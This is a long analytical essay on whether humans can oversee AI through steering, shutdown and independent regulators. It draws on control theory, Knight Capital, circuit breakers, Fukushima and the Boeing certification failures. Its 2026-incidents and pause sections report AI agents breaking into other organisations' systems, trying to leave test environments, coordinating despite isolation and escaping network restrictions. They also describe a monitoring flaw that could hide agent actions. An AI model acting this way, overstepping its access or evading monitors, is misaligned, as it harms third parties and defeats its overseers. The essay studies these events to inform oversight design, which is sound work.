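With 1,000 independent deviations that each double every T seconds, the requirement is 1,000/T bits per second. That is about 0.28 bits per second if they double every hour, about 17 if they double every minute, and 1,000 if they double every second.

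For comparison, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces about 10 characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the text is so predictable. The record holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded took 5.5 seconds to memorise the starting position, one of about 2⁶⁵ possibilities, which is a rate of about 12 bits per second. The rates in the paper's table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

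At 10 bits per second, one person could in principle hold all 1,000 deviations steady with less than 3 per cent of their capacity if the deviations doubled every hour. If they doubled every second, it would take 100 people, or between 20 and 200 using the highest and lowest rates in Zheng and Meister's table. The comparison is fair because both figures leave out irrelevant detail. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the human rate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, so a typist who strikes the same key slightly harder adds nothing to it.

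A hundred people is still an optimistic figure. Keeping 100 on duty around the clock would take about 420 employees working forty-hour weeks. Each person on duty would have to handle ten deviations at once, all doubling every second, although Zheng and Meister stress that people can think about only one thing at a time. The bits each person needed would also have to be sorted from the rest beforehand. The human senses take in about a billion bits per second, so getting data to people is much easier than getting them to act on it.

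Machines do not have this difficulty. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second can carry enough information to correct 100 million deviations that each double in size every second. Engineers have long used thermostats and autopilots to make corrections that are too fast or too numerous for people, who only choose the setting. An overseer could also use automatic controllers, but would have to trust them, and they would be additional machines to watch.

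A well-chosen alarm threshold can also greatly reduce communication. Khojasteh and colleagues distinguish the information a controller has from the information a sensor sends. If the sensor reports only when a deviation crosses a threshold, its silence also carries information. With no delay, the sensor can then send reports at any positive rate, however low, and the controller still gets enough information. The ministry could have its soil probes report only when the count of living organisms fell by a tenth, as long as it knew that the probes were working.

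Delay removes this advantage. For a single deviation, the timing of the alarm carries no useful information once the delay reaches one doubling time. Delay can also increase the amount of data that regular reports require. If probes report daily, but each report can take ten days to get through and has to wait for the one before it, the probes may have to send ten times as many bits.

### A short enough delay

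A late correction can do harm even if it carries plenty of information. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, work through the simplest case, in which a single deviation grows in proportion to its size and the overseer pushes back in proportion to its size some time earlier. Let g be the strength of the push relative to the growth. Without delay, any g above 1 brings the deviation back to zero.

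With a delay, the correction strength g can also be too large, because the deviation has changed by the time the overseer corrects it. The deviation dies away only if the delay is shorter than 1.44 doubling times multiplied by arccos(1/g)/√(g² − 1). That fraction is always less than 1, so no correction strength works once the delay reaches about 1.44 doubling times.

| Strength of correction (g) | Delay must be under | Deviation that remains under a steady push (g = 2 counts as 1) |
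|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.35 doubling times | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.09 doubling times | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 doubling times | 1 |
| 5 | 0.40 doubling times | 0.25 |

The last column adds a constant outside push, such as heat that a plant keeps releasing. An overseer who corrects gently can be slow but must accept a large deviation, while firm correction requires speed. No real overseer would therefore want to come near the limit of 1.44.

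The delay runs from a change in the system to the effect of the correction. It includes the detection lag, which is the time from the start of a failure until the overseer learns of it, and the time needed to reach a decision and carry it out. A ministry that needs two and a half months for a survey, an inquiry and an order can control only deviations that take more than about seven weeks to double. If algae in a reservoir double every week, its officials have at most ten days from sample to treatment.

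Landry and Ellen argue that an AI's code copies itself in milliseconds and its hardware in weeks, and the delay condition gives very different results for each. Suppose harmful machinery doubles every two weeks. An overseer would have up to 20 days to respond, and 1,000 independent cases would need less than a thousandth of a bit per second. Harmful code that doubled every ten milliseconds would allow about 14 milliseconds, far less than a human reaction time, and 1,000 cases would need 100,000 bits per second. People could perhaps steer the machinery, but never the code. But code cannot keep doubling without more hardware to run on, so an overseer who reliably controls the hardware's growth also limits the code's. How much damage the code could do within that limit is a separate question.

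Overseers can overcome the delay condition by predicting. In Kunisch and Rodrigues, the controller estimates the present deviation, projects it forward to when the correction will arrive, adds the effect of corrections already on their way, and responds to the result. With a perfect model and a known delay, this works even when the delay exceeds 1.44 doubling times. The way deviations grow may change over time, but the controller has to know those changes in advance.

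Prediction works much less well with a flawed model. An error in the starting estimate keeps doubling during the delay, and an error in the growth rate is about as bad. If officials think a deviation doubles every 24 hours when it doubles every 22, their ten-day forecast will be too low by almost half. An overseer who relies on prediction can act more slowly but needs to know more about the AI, and a self-sustaining AI that redesigns itself would keep making that knowledge out of date. A slow overseer therefore still faces Ellen's objection that nobody can simulate the AI well enough.

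### What the mathematics leaves out

For linear systems with a known law, the comparison in premise 5 is possible because the control needed and the control people can supply can both be measured in bits per second. Either can be larger. One person is enough for 1,000 deviations that double hourly, but a large institution may not be enough if they double every second. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the unstable deviations in a machine economy or measured how fast they grow. The number could be far smaller if many deviations share a cause that a single correction removes, or far larger if each new design adds its own deviations.

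Real AI systems aren't linear either. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that, in linear systems, similar methods cover keeping a system near one point, keeping it within a set of states, and recovering it from any state, and lead to the same data-rate theorem. In nonlinear systems, these are fundamentally different problems. Keeping the environment survivable means keeping it within a set of states, so a result about returning to a point may be of little use to an overseer. The theorem also assumes a known system. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) calls the minimum data rate difficult to find, in general, when the system's parameters are uncertain, even for linear systems.

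A process can also be lethal without being unstable. The solvent in the earlier example levels off at 289 grams per hectare, so under the data-rate theorem, stabilising it requires no information. But the soil organisms die at 100 grams, and protecting them requires the information in the ecologist's worm count. An overseer who meets every minimum in this section may therefore still fail.

Finally, these models assume that deviations don't react to the overseer. The sensor measures the state exactly, and the growth rate stays the same whether or not anyone is watching. Plants that move their venting to days without inspections break that assumption. For a system that adapts to its overseers, the data-rate theorem and the delay condition are best read as the minimum an overseer would need under favorable conditions.

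### Detection lags in the 2026 incidents

Real detection lags are easier to find than real doubling times. In 2026, several companies reported that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had done things nobody had authorised. The table gives a range where the exact day of an event is unknown.

| Case | Outcome | Start | Who learned of it, and when | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
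| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Agents broke into the company's systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | At most 5 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | An OpenAI agent reached non-public files | June | OpenAI, in August; the government, on 10 September | 1–3 months for OpenAI, over 10 weeks for the government |
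| Anthropic's tests | Models caused breaches during testing | From April | The public, on 30 July | 3–4 months to disclosure |
| Google's test | Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | The public, on 18 September | 3½–4½ months to disclosure |
| Meta | Staff could see data they had no right to see | March | Meta, the same day or soon after | Exposure lasted over 2 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | Malicious code offered to a software project | During the runs | The project's maintainer, who rejected it | None, since the check came first |
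| Unnamed company | Data stolen and files encrypted | Later in 2026 | The company's staff, after an outage | About 4½ hours, unverified |

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. Hugging Face hosts AI models and tools, and the agents came from a security test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which carried Reuters reporting, the agent tried to leave its test environment around 9 July. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the two companies first spoke about it around 20 July. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not describe them.

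The victim therefore knew about the attack before the company running the agents knew that its agents were responsible. This fits the claim that outsiders can notice harm from its results without understanding the system that causes it. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own investigators, and most victims would probably have taken longer to notice.

The lag also depends on when one thinks the failure began. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) dates the first probing of Hugging Face to 13 May. That date needs better confirmation, but if it is right, OpenAI took 68 days to identify the link between its agents and Hugging Face.

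The agents produced far more than a person could follow. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. At a minute for each message or file, one reader would need 29 forty-hour weeks. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the attack involved about 17,600 actions. Over three days, that averages about four a minute, so an overseer working day and night would have about 15 seconds to judge each one.

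But no overseer needed to read all 70,000 messages. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so a single message between two of them was enough to show that the isolation had failed. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do, and it reports that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident. That is the company's own judgement after the event. If it is right, the nine days resulted from missing monitoring and are little evidence of the limits on monitoring in general.

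Steering could not have kept up with the growth in the number of agents involved. Shivam's article on the agents' coordination describes how more than 50 agents found their main message board within hours, and about 1,200 took part over the following days. Going from one agent to 50 takes between five and six doublings. With a lag of nine days, simple steering works only if the doubling time is longer than about six days. The growth ended anyway because the number of agents was limited, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion without steering anyone's AI. Real growth often reaches a limit like this, which the linear models leave out. Whether the limit helps depends on how much damage happens before growth reaches it.

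In the Medicare case, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found to be affected. Accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed the activity. The table gives August, but *The Tireless Threat* (2026), a newsletter from AI Central, says that OpenAI told the Australian authorities three months after detecting it, which would put detection in June. It also dates the agents' wider probing of public databases to March or earlier. Either way, the government had to wait at least ten weeks. A regulator that depends on the company for its information is delayed both by the time the company takes to detect a problem and by the time it then takes to report it.

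The newsletter that reported Google's test also describes a failure that OpenAI detected but could not fix. Agents had posted 53 images from users on public websites, and OpenAI could no longer tell whose they were. Shorter lags would help in such a case only if they were short enough for an overseer to stop the posting.

The lags of months in Anthropic's and Google's tests are upper limits, because the companies may have known well before they told the public. Meta's case was over much faster. An engineer followed an AI agent's bad advice, and the resulting exposure lasted over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta said nobody had mishandled any user data. The failure happened inside Meta's own systems, where staff could see and reverse it.

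In the UK institute's runs, the maintainer, who decides which changes a software project accepts, examined the code before it could take effect. The AI has to wait for an overseer in this position, so a slow review delays production but does not reduce safety. This only works for actions that have to pass through a checkpoint, and a maintainer with thousands of changes to review would soon reach the limit of 10 bits per second.

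Attacks reported later in the year were faster still. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an intrusion in late October that took less than half a day. *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* (Bureau of AI, 2026) cites David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency who was helping the victim of another attack. He said that AI agents had stolen the company's data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes, and that the company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours. Nobody has independently confirmed his account. If it is accurate, cutting the lag from hours to half an hour would still have been too little to stop the attack.

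These cases are a biased sample. They exclude failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the true average detection lag could be much longer than the table suggests. They also exclude failures that overseers caught so early that they never became news.

None of the systems was self-sustaining. They ran on hardware that people owned and maintained, and OpenAI could pause training after the incidents while it added safeguards. Its staff could also search their own records to find out what the agents had done, once they knew to look. An overseer of a self-sustaining AI would probably have less access, so the lags would likely be longer than those of 2026.

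## Whether stopping a system is easier than steering it

Stopping a system means ending or suspending its operation without correcting the fault. A shutdown authority can end an AI's failure without understanding it, just as someone who smells gas can turn it off at the mains without knowing which pipe is leaking. Stopping is probably the best option left to a defender of external oversight who accepts that people are too slow, or too few, to steer a self-sustaining AI.

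### One response to every disturbance

Ashby's law of requisite variety calls for many responses only when, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Stopping the system removes that condition. Suppose the officials who protect the river can close the chip plants as well as cool the water. The plants might have warmed the river by 0, 1, 2 or 3 °C that day, but once closed they warm it by 0 °C in every case. Closing them is the extreme case of buffering, so one response is enough however many disturbances are possible.

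Stopping a system also takes far less information than steering it. Correcting a thousand independent deviations that each double every second takes 1,000 bits per second for as long as the system runs, whereas a decision to stop takes one bit.

Stopping a system also gives the overseer more time than steering it. Suppose a harmful process doubles every hour and becomes lethal at 1,000 times the size at which a monitor first notices it. An overseer who steers without predicting has to keep the delay in each correction below about 1.44 hours. An overseer who stops the process has almost ten hours to do so, because ten doublings multiply its size by about 1,000. If the monitor notices the process only at an eighth of the lethal size, three hours remain. This assumes that the harm stops growing when the system stops, which is not always true.

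A stop therefore still has four needs:

1. Someone has to detect the danger before the damage is permanent.
2. The lever, meaning whatever stops the system, has to work on every part that could go on doing harm.
3. The system needs a safe state, a condition in which it does no further serious harm once stopped.
4. Whoever holds the lever has to be willing to bear the cost of using it.

The fourth need conflicts with the first. An overseer who stops the system without a diagnosis will often stop it unnecessarily. Suppose a real danger arises once in ten years and a false alarm sounds once a month. There will be 120 false alarms for each real danger, and if each stop loses a day's output, the overseer loses 12 days of production a year to false alarms. Investigating every alarm before stopping the system would avoid most of that loss, but the overseer would then again need to understand failures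 quickly.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had the authority to stop its own software at any time. In late July 2012 it installed new code in the router that sent its orders to the market. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the code triggered a defective function that Knight had left in the router, and the router could then not recognise when it had filled an order. When the market opened on 1 August, the router began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for.

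While processing 212 small orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, according to the SEC's order against Knight. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74, which it would have to buy back. Knight lost over $460 million on these positions.

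Knight could have detected the problem early. Investment Executive reported that the faulty code generated automated emails before the market opened and that Knight did not act on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a case summary for law students, also notes that Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not linked to its order system, so orders did not stop automatically when the firm exceeded its financial limits.

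Knight went on sending orders while its technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse because those servers then began to run the old function too. A technician who knew nothing about the code but could disconnect the router would have done better. If the positions built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million in positions instead of $6.65 billion and, at the same rate of loss, a loss of about $51 million.

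Knight's experience mostly supports the view that stopping a system is easier than steering it, but the harm continued after the stop. Knight still held the positions after the router stopped sending orders, and it lost about another $66 million for each 1 per cent that prices moved against them. It could sell them, at a cost to the firm, only because other investors were willing to buy, whereas a failed AI may leave behind things that nobody can sell or remove.

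### A halt that traders can see coming

Financial regulators have also built stops that take effect without a human decision. *Refresher on U.S. Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (Wagner, 2020) describes the US rules, which halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day. The first two thresholds normally bring a 15-minute halt, and the third ends trading for the day. The rules cover shares, options and futures together, because sellers shut out of one market could otherwise move to another.

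The breakers halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. They had done so only once before, in 1997, according to *2020 hindsight*, a review by the law firm Sidley. On each of the first three days, prices recovered slightly after the halt, then fell again and closed below the level at which trading had stopped. None of the four falls reached 13 per cent.

Whether the halts helped is harder to say, because we can't compare those days with the same days without halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But it also found that investors traded more and bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased, according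 to DerivSource, although the federation represents the exchanges that operate the circuit breakers. The halts were also slightly uneven, since the first study found significant differences in when exchanges reopened.

These circuit breakers did not have to identify why investors were selling. They also had an unusually good safe state, because a 15-minute halt in trading does little damage to most people. Stopping a power grid or a water supply would do more harm.

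China's attempt went much worse. Its circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5 per cent fall in the main index of large companies would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall would end it for the day. The market reached both thresholds that afternoon. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of opening, the second only a minute or two after the first halt ended. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

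Economists call the likely cause the magnet effect. Suppose an investor expects to lose 3 per cent if a halt delays her sale until the next day, but only 1 per cent if she sells in a hurry. She should sell at once if the chance of a halt is greater than one in three, and otherwise wait. Her sale pushes the price down and makes a halt more likely, which may persuade the next investor to sell. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance researcher, had described this danger in a theoretical model in 1994. Traders in the model bring their trades forward when the price nears the threshold, so the breaker can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

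China's design probably strengthened the effect. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day, whereas in the US the second threshold is six points beyond the first and triggers only another short halt. Chinese shares also had other reasons to fall that week, including a weakening currency, so it is uncertain how much of the fall the breaker caused.

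This is the clearest case of an overseer's rule becoming part of the behaviour it regulates, as the counter-reply to external oversight predicts. Investors were reacting to the regulator as well as to the economy, so a regulator who studied only their behaviour before the rule would have misjudged them. The US breakers were just as much a part of their market but did not produce the same spiral in 2020, which suggests that being part of the joint system made the rule harder to design well, but not impossible.

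An AI could produce a magnet effect without any wish to resist its overseers. Suppose the ministry closes the chip plants when solvent in the soil reaches 60 grams per hectare, below the 100 at which organisms start to die. If the level normally rises by 20 grams a month, the ministry has two months to carry out the closure. But the plants' scheduling software may learn that high readings lead to closures, and move production earlier to get it done before one. If the level then rises by 60 grams a month, the ministry has only 20 days. A limit on how fast the plants may release solvent would help more than a secret threshold, because it also limits how much they can release when production is rushed.

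### Shutdown at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had three reactors running when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. All three shut down automatically, as designed. This met three of the four needs within moments, because the instruments detected the shaking, the control rods ended the chain reaction in each reactor, and nobody had to decide whether shutting down was worth it.

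The missing one was a safe state. Splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments that keep decaying and giving off heat even after the chain reaction stops. The table gives approximate values for this decay heat, calculated with a standard formula, for a reactor that has operated for a year and has a full thermal power of 2,381 megawatts, the same as Fukushima's second and third units.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
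|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 152 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 26 megawatts |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 11 megawatts |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 3 megawatts |

Eleven megawatts of heat will boil away about 16 tonnes of cold water an hour, which someone has to keep replacing. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Cooling failed, and over the following days the fuel in all three reactors melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several of the buildings, and more than 100,000 people left their homes. The Japanese government did not declare the reactors stable and cold until December.

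A reactor that has been shut down becomes safe only if pumps, electricity and staff keep working. Similarly, an overseer who cuts the power to a troubled machine economy might disable the equipment that contains its toxic waste. The overseer would then need an independent way to run that equipment and would have to know in advance which parts must stay on, which takes much more knowledge than turning off a gas supply.

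Other harms are already outside the system by the time anyone stops it. Stopping it may still limit these harms, depending on how they develop afterwards.

Some harms fade once their source is stopped. When the chip plants close, the solvent in the soil decays. In normal operation, the solvent passes the danger level of 100 grams after about 122 days, so closing the plants before then keeps the soil below that level. But if the closed plants went on leaking at the same rate for 60 days, the ministry would have to close them by day 62. To know how long it can wait, the ministry has to know whether the plants will keep leaking after they close.

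Other effects persist after a system is stopped. Lead stays in a field long after the smelter has closed, so stopping prevents further damage but does not undo the damage already done. Some effects also grow by themselves. If the AI had released a toxic alga that doubled every week, switching off every machine the AI runs on would not slow the alga down. Nor would it stop software that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

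For effects that grow, the overseer must steer again, and needs the information and speed that steering requires. Stopping a system can bring every disturbance inside it to the same outcome, but it does nothing to disturbances that no longer need the system. Ellen's argument concerns unforeseen effects that spread through the environment, so at least some of them could continue without the system. How many would do so is an empirical question, and it matters more to the case for shutdown than how quickly the system can be stopped.

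### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each stopped some of their own work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The stoppages affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, and pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

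| Company and time | What it stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Different for each task | A restricted way of running code returned fairly quickly |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run, which was still on hold on 18 August | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products |
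| Anthropic, summer | Some reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Other training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | Announced on 25 September; training resumed on 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research and product releases |

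OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first two pauses and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists the work that continued. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some training for similar reasons. Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it kept to its safety rules, according to Mills and Sabin (2026) in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

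In August, OpenAI also adopted a rule for pausing an activity before staff have diagnosed the problem. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Knight's technicians in effect did the opposite and waited for a reason to stop. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

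On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. In July, OpenAI had taken nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Detection was much faster in September, and stopping the run was now the slowest step.

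Fast detection also helps only with actions the monitors can see. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, and it fixed previously unknown flaws that they found. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October.

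Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model in the autumn because it wanted better security and alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay did not follow an incident. The company's stock market filing in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, very likely the same one. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

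Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Its view is still that something in the schedule moved, since a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. An embedded evaluator could settle whether it did, if the company gave one access to the training schedule.

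In early December 2026, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, while Anthropic's pretraining was to stay on hold until at least January. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and dozens of its engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours slowing down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable".

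The companies showed that they could stop training and would accept some losses to do so. But training is about the easiest part of an AI business to stop, because no customer depends yet on a model still in training. A halted run also has a nearly perfect safe state, since the developer can save the model and continue later. Neither company had to switch off a system that ran hospitals or pumped water. A self-sustaining AI might well be doing both, and competition makes stopping such a system even harder.

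### A stop that works 999 times in 1,000

Suppose that a shutdown authority meets all four needs 99.9 per cent of the time, and that a dangerous failure requires a stop ten times a year, or 1,000 times in a century. The chance that every stop succeeds is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one stop fails is about 63 per cent. Over the 500 years that Ellen suggests considering, that chance rises to more than 99 per cent.

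To keep the chance below 1 per cent in a century, the stop could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. An easier way to achieve the same result is to steer the system well, so that it needs stopping less often. If a dangerous failure occurs only once in ten years, the original 99.9 per cent reliability is enough to keep the century's risk at about 1 per cent.

A second lever greatly reduces the risk if it fails independently of the first. If each lever fails once in 1,000 attempts, both would fail together once in a million, which brings the risk over a century down to 0.1 per cent. But if a tenth of each lever's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, the risk is almost 10 per cent. For example, a power cut might disable both the remote switch and the telephones that staff would use to order a manual shutdown.

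Engineers would also struggle to know whether a lever was reliable enough. They would need about 300,000 successful tests in a row to be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts. At ten tests a day, that would take 82 years. A self-sustaining AI would have redesigned itself many times by then, so the early tests would provide little evidence about whether the lever could stop the current version.

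The calculation assumes that people keep restarting the AI after dangerous failures. If they switched it off permanently after the first one, they would run the 0.1 per cent risk only once. They face the risk repeatedly because they want the AI's benefits as well as protection from it, and a society willing to give up those benefits could avoid most of the risk.

The calculation also treats every failed stop as final, though many would not be. On 20 September the automatic shutdown failed and a manual one worked. If people can rescue 99 failed stops out of 100 before the damage is permanent, only one stop in 100,000 ends in disaster, and the 63 per cent falls to about 1 per cent. Slow dangers are therefore much easier to handle than fast ones, because a process that takes a year to become lethal leaves time to cut the power, then cut the fuel supply, and finally send in people with tools.

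If all failures are recoverable, the chance of at least one hardly matters. The overseer can expect about one failed stop a century and should consider how much harm each one does. Overseers can also learn from failures. If every failure led to a repair that halved the failure rate, the average wait for the next one would grow from 100 years to 200 and then to 400. Aviation became safe in roughly this way, through accidents that killed many people but left others to investigate them. If a process could kill everyone, its overseer couldn't count on learning from failures and would need a way of stopping it that was reliable enough from the start.

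## Whether overseers stay independent of what they oversee

A shutdown lever protects people only if whoever holds it can tell when to pull it and is willing to do so. The counter-reply to external oversight predicts that close contact with an AI will wear away that ability, that willingness, or both. There are three routes by which this could happen, and the ministry in the solvent example could take any of them:

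1. It relies on the system's own reports, for example by reading soil data from the plants' probes.
2. It relies on the system's tools or staff to judge, for example by taking its own samples but letting the AI's software decide whether they are dangerous.
3. It gains from letting the system run, for example because its budget comes from a levy on chips.

The power to intervene is not on this list, because an overseer can act on a system without depending on it. The counter-reply holds only if intervention leads to dependence in practice.

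The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a good test case because it has great power over the aircraft manufacturer Boeing and works with the company every day. Landry also uses it as an example.

### How Boeing's employees came to certify Boeing's aircraft

The FAA has to approve a new type of aircraft before anyone can sell it in the United States. The agency has too few staff to check every part, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the checking, as US law allows. The fullest account of this arrangement is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

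Under a programme that began in 2005, the FAA authorises a whole company to do certification work on its behalf. The company sets up a unit of its own employees for this, known as authorised representatives, and the FAA supervises the unit.

Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate, with good reason, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any official does. Authorities would need many more officials to do without them. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

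But all three routes apply to an authorised representative. Boeing supplies her information, she makes the judgement as a Boeing engineer, and Boeing pays her salary.

### What investigators found after the two crashes

Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people: a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft had a new software feature, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Each aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and the pilots could not overcome the software.

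Investigators found evidence of all three routes. The House committee identified several cases in which authorised representatives knew of safety problems and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised the problems inside Boeing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

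The inspector general also concluded that Boeing's unit was not set up to keep its members adequately independent. Many FAA employees had similar doubts. In a 2020 survey, 54 per cent of those in the aircraft certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately.

In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives reported "undue pressure". The FAA itself also came under pressure. The House Transportation Committee described senior managers there overruling their own technical experts in favour of Boeing's business interests, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on another model. The agency was also slow to enforce penalties. Boeing had paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. The committee cited press reports that by mid-2019 Boeing had broken some of those terms and the FAA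 had not demanded the money.

These findings do not show how many approvals would have gone differently with independent staff. The committee claimed only that a fuller review might have prevented the crashes. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, and the inspector general agreed that they had followed the established process. The regulator could therefore misunderstand a critical system even when everyone followed the procedure.

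### The door plug

Landry's example is the panel that came off an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight on 5 January 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, traced the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, 2025).

The panel, or door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an exit. In September 2023, workers opened it so that others could repair nearby rivets, and nobody put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's procedure required a written record whenever someone removed a part, and that record would have led to an inspection. Workers didn't write one, so nobody inspected the plug. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*, it crept upwards over 154 flights before it broke away. Eight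 people had minor injuries.

This is a simple case of reliance on reports. The inspection that should have caught the mistake depended on paperwork from the people who made it, although anyone who looked at the plug could have seen the empty bolt holes.

The NTSB criticized the FAA for a different reason. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 suspected violations, but they didn't cite the procedure for removing parts in any of them. Yet that procedure had come up in 16 compliance cases since 2018, nine disclosed by Boeing and seven raised by the FAA. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. The problem kept recurring, although the FAA had accepted every correction.

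The inspectors knew this history, but the FAA's systems for planning audits and keeping records made little use of it. One tool rated factories by risk, and none of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed knew how it identified areas to examine. The agency typically kept enforcement records for only five years.

The FAA had found seven of the 16 cases itself, so it had independent information. A regulator with no ties to Boeing but the same records system might have missed the pattern too. Accepting one failed correction after another looks more like reliance on Boeing's judgement, although the FAA may have had no good way to check whether a correction had worked.

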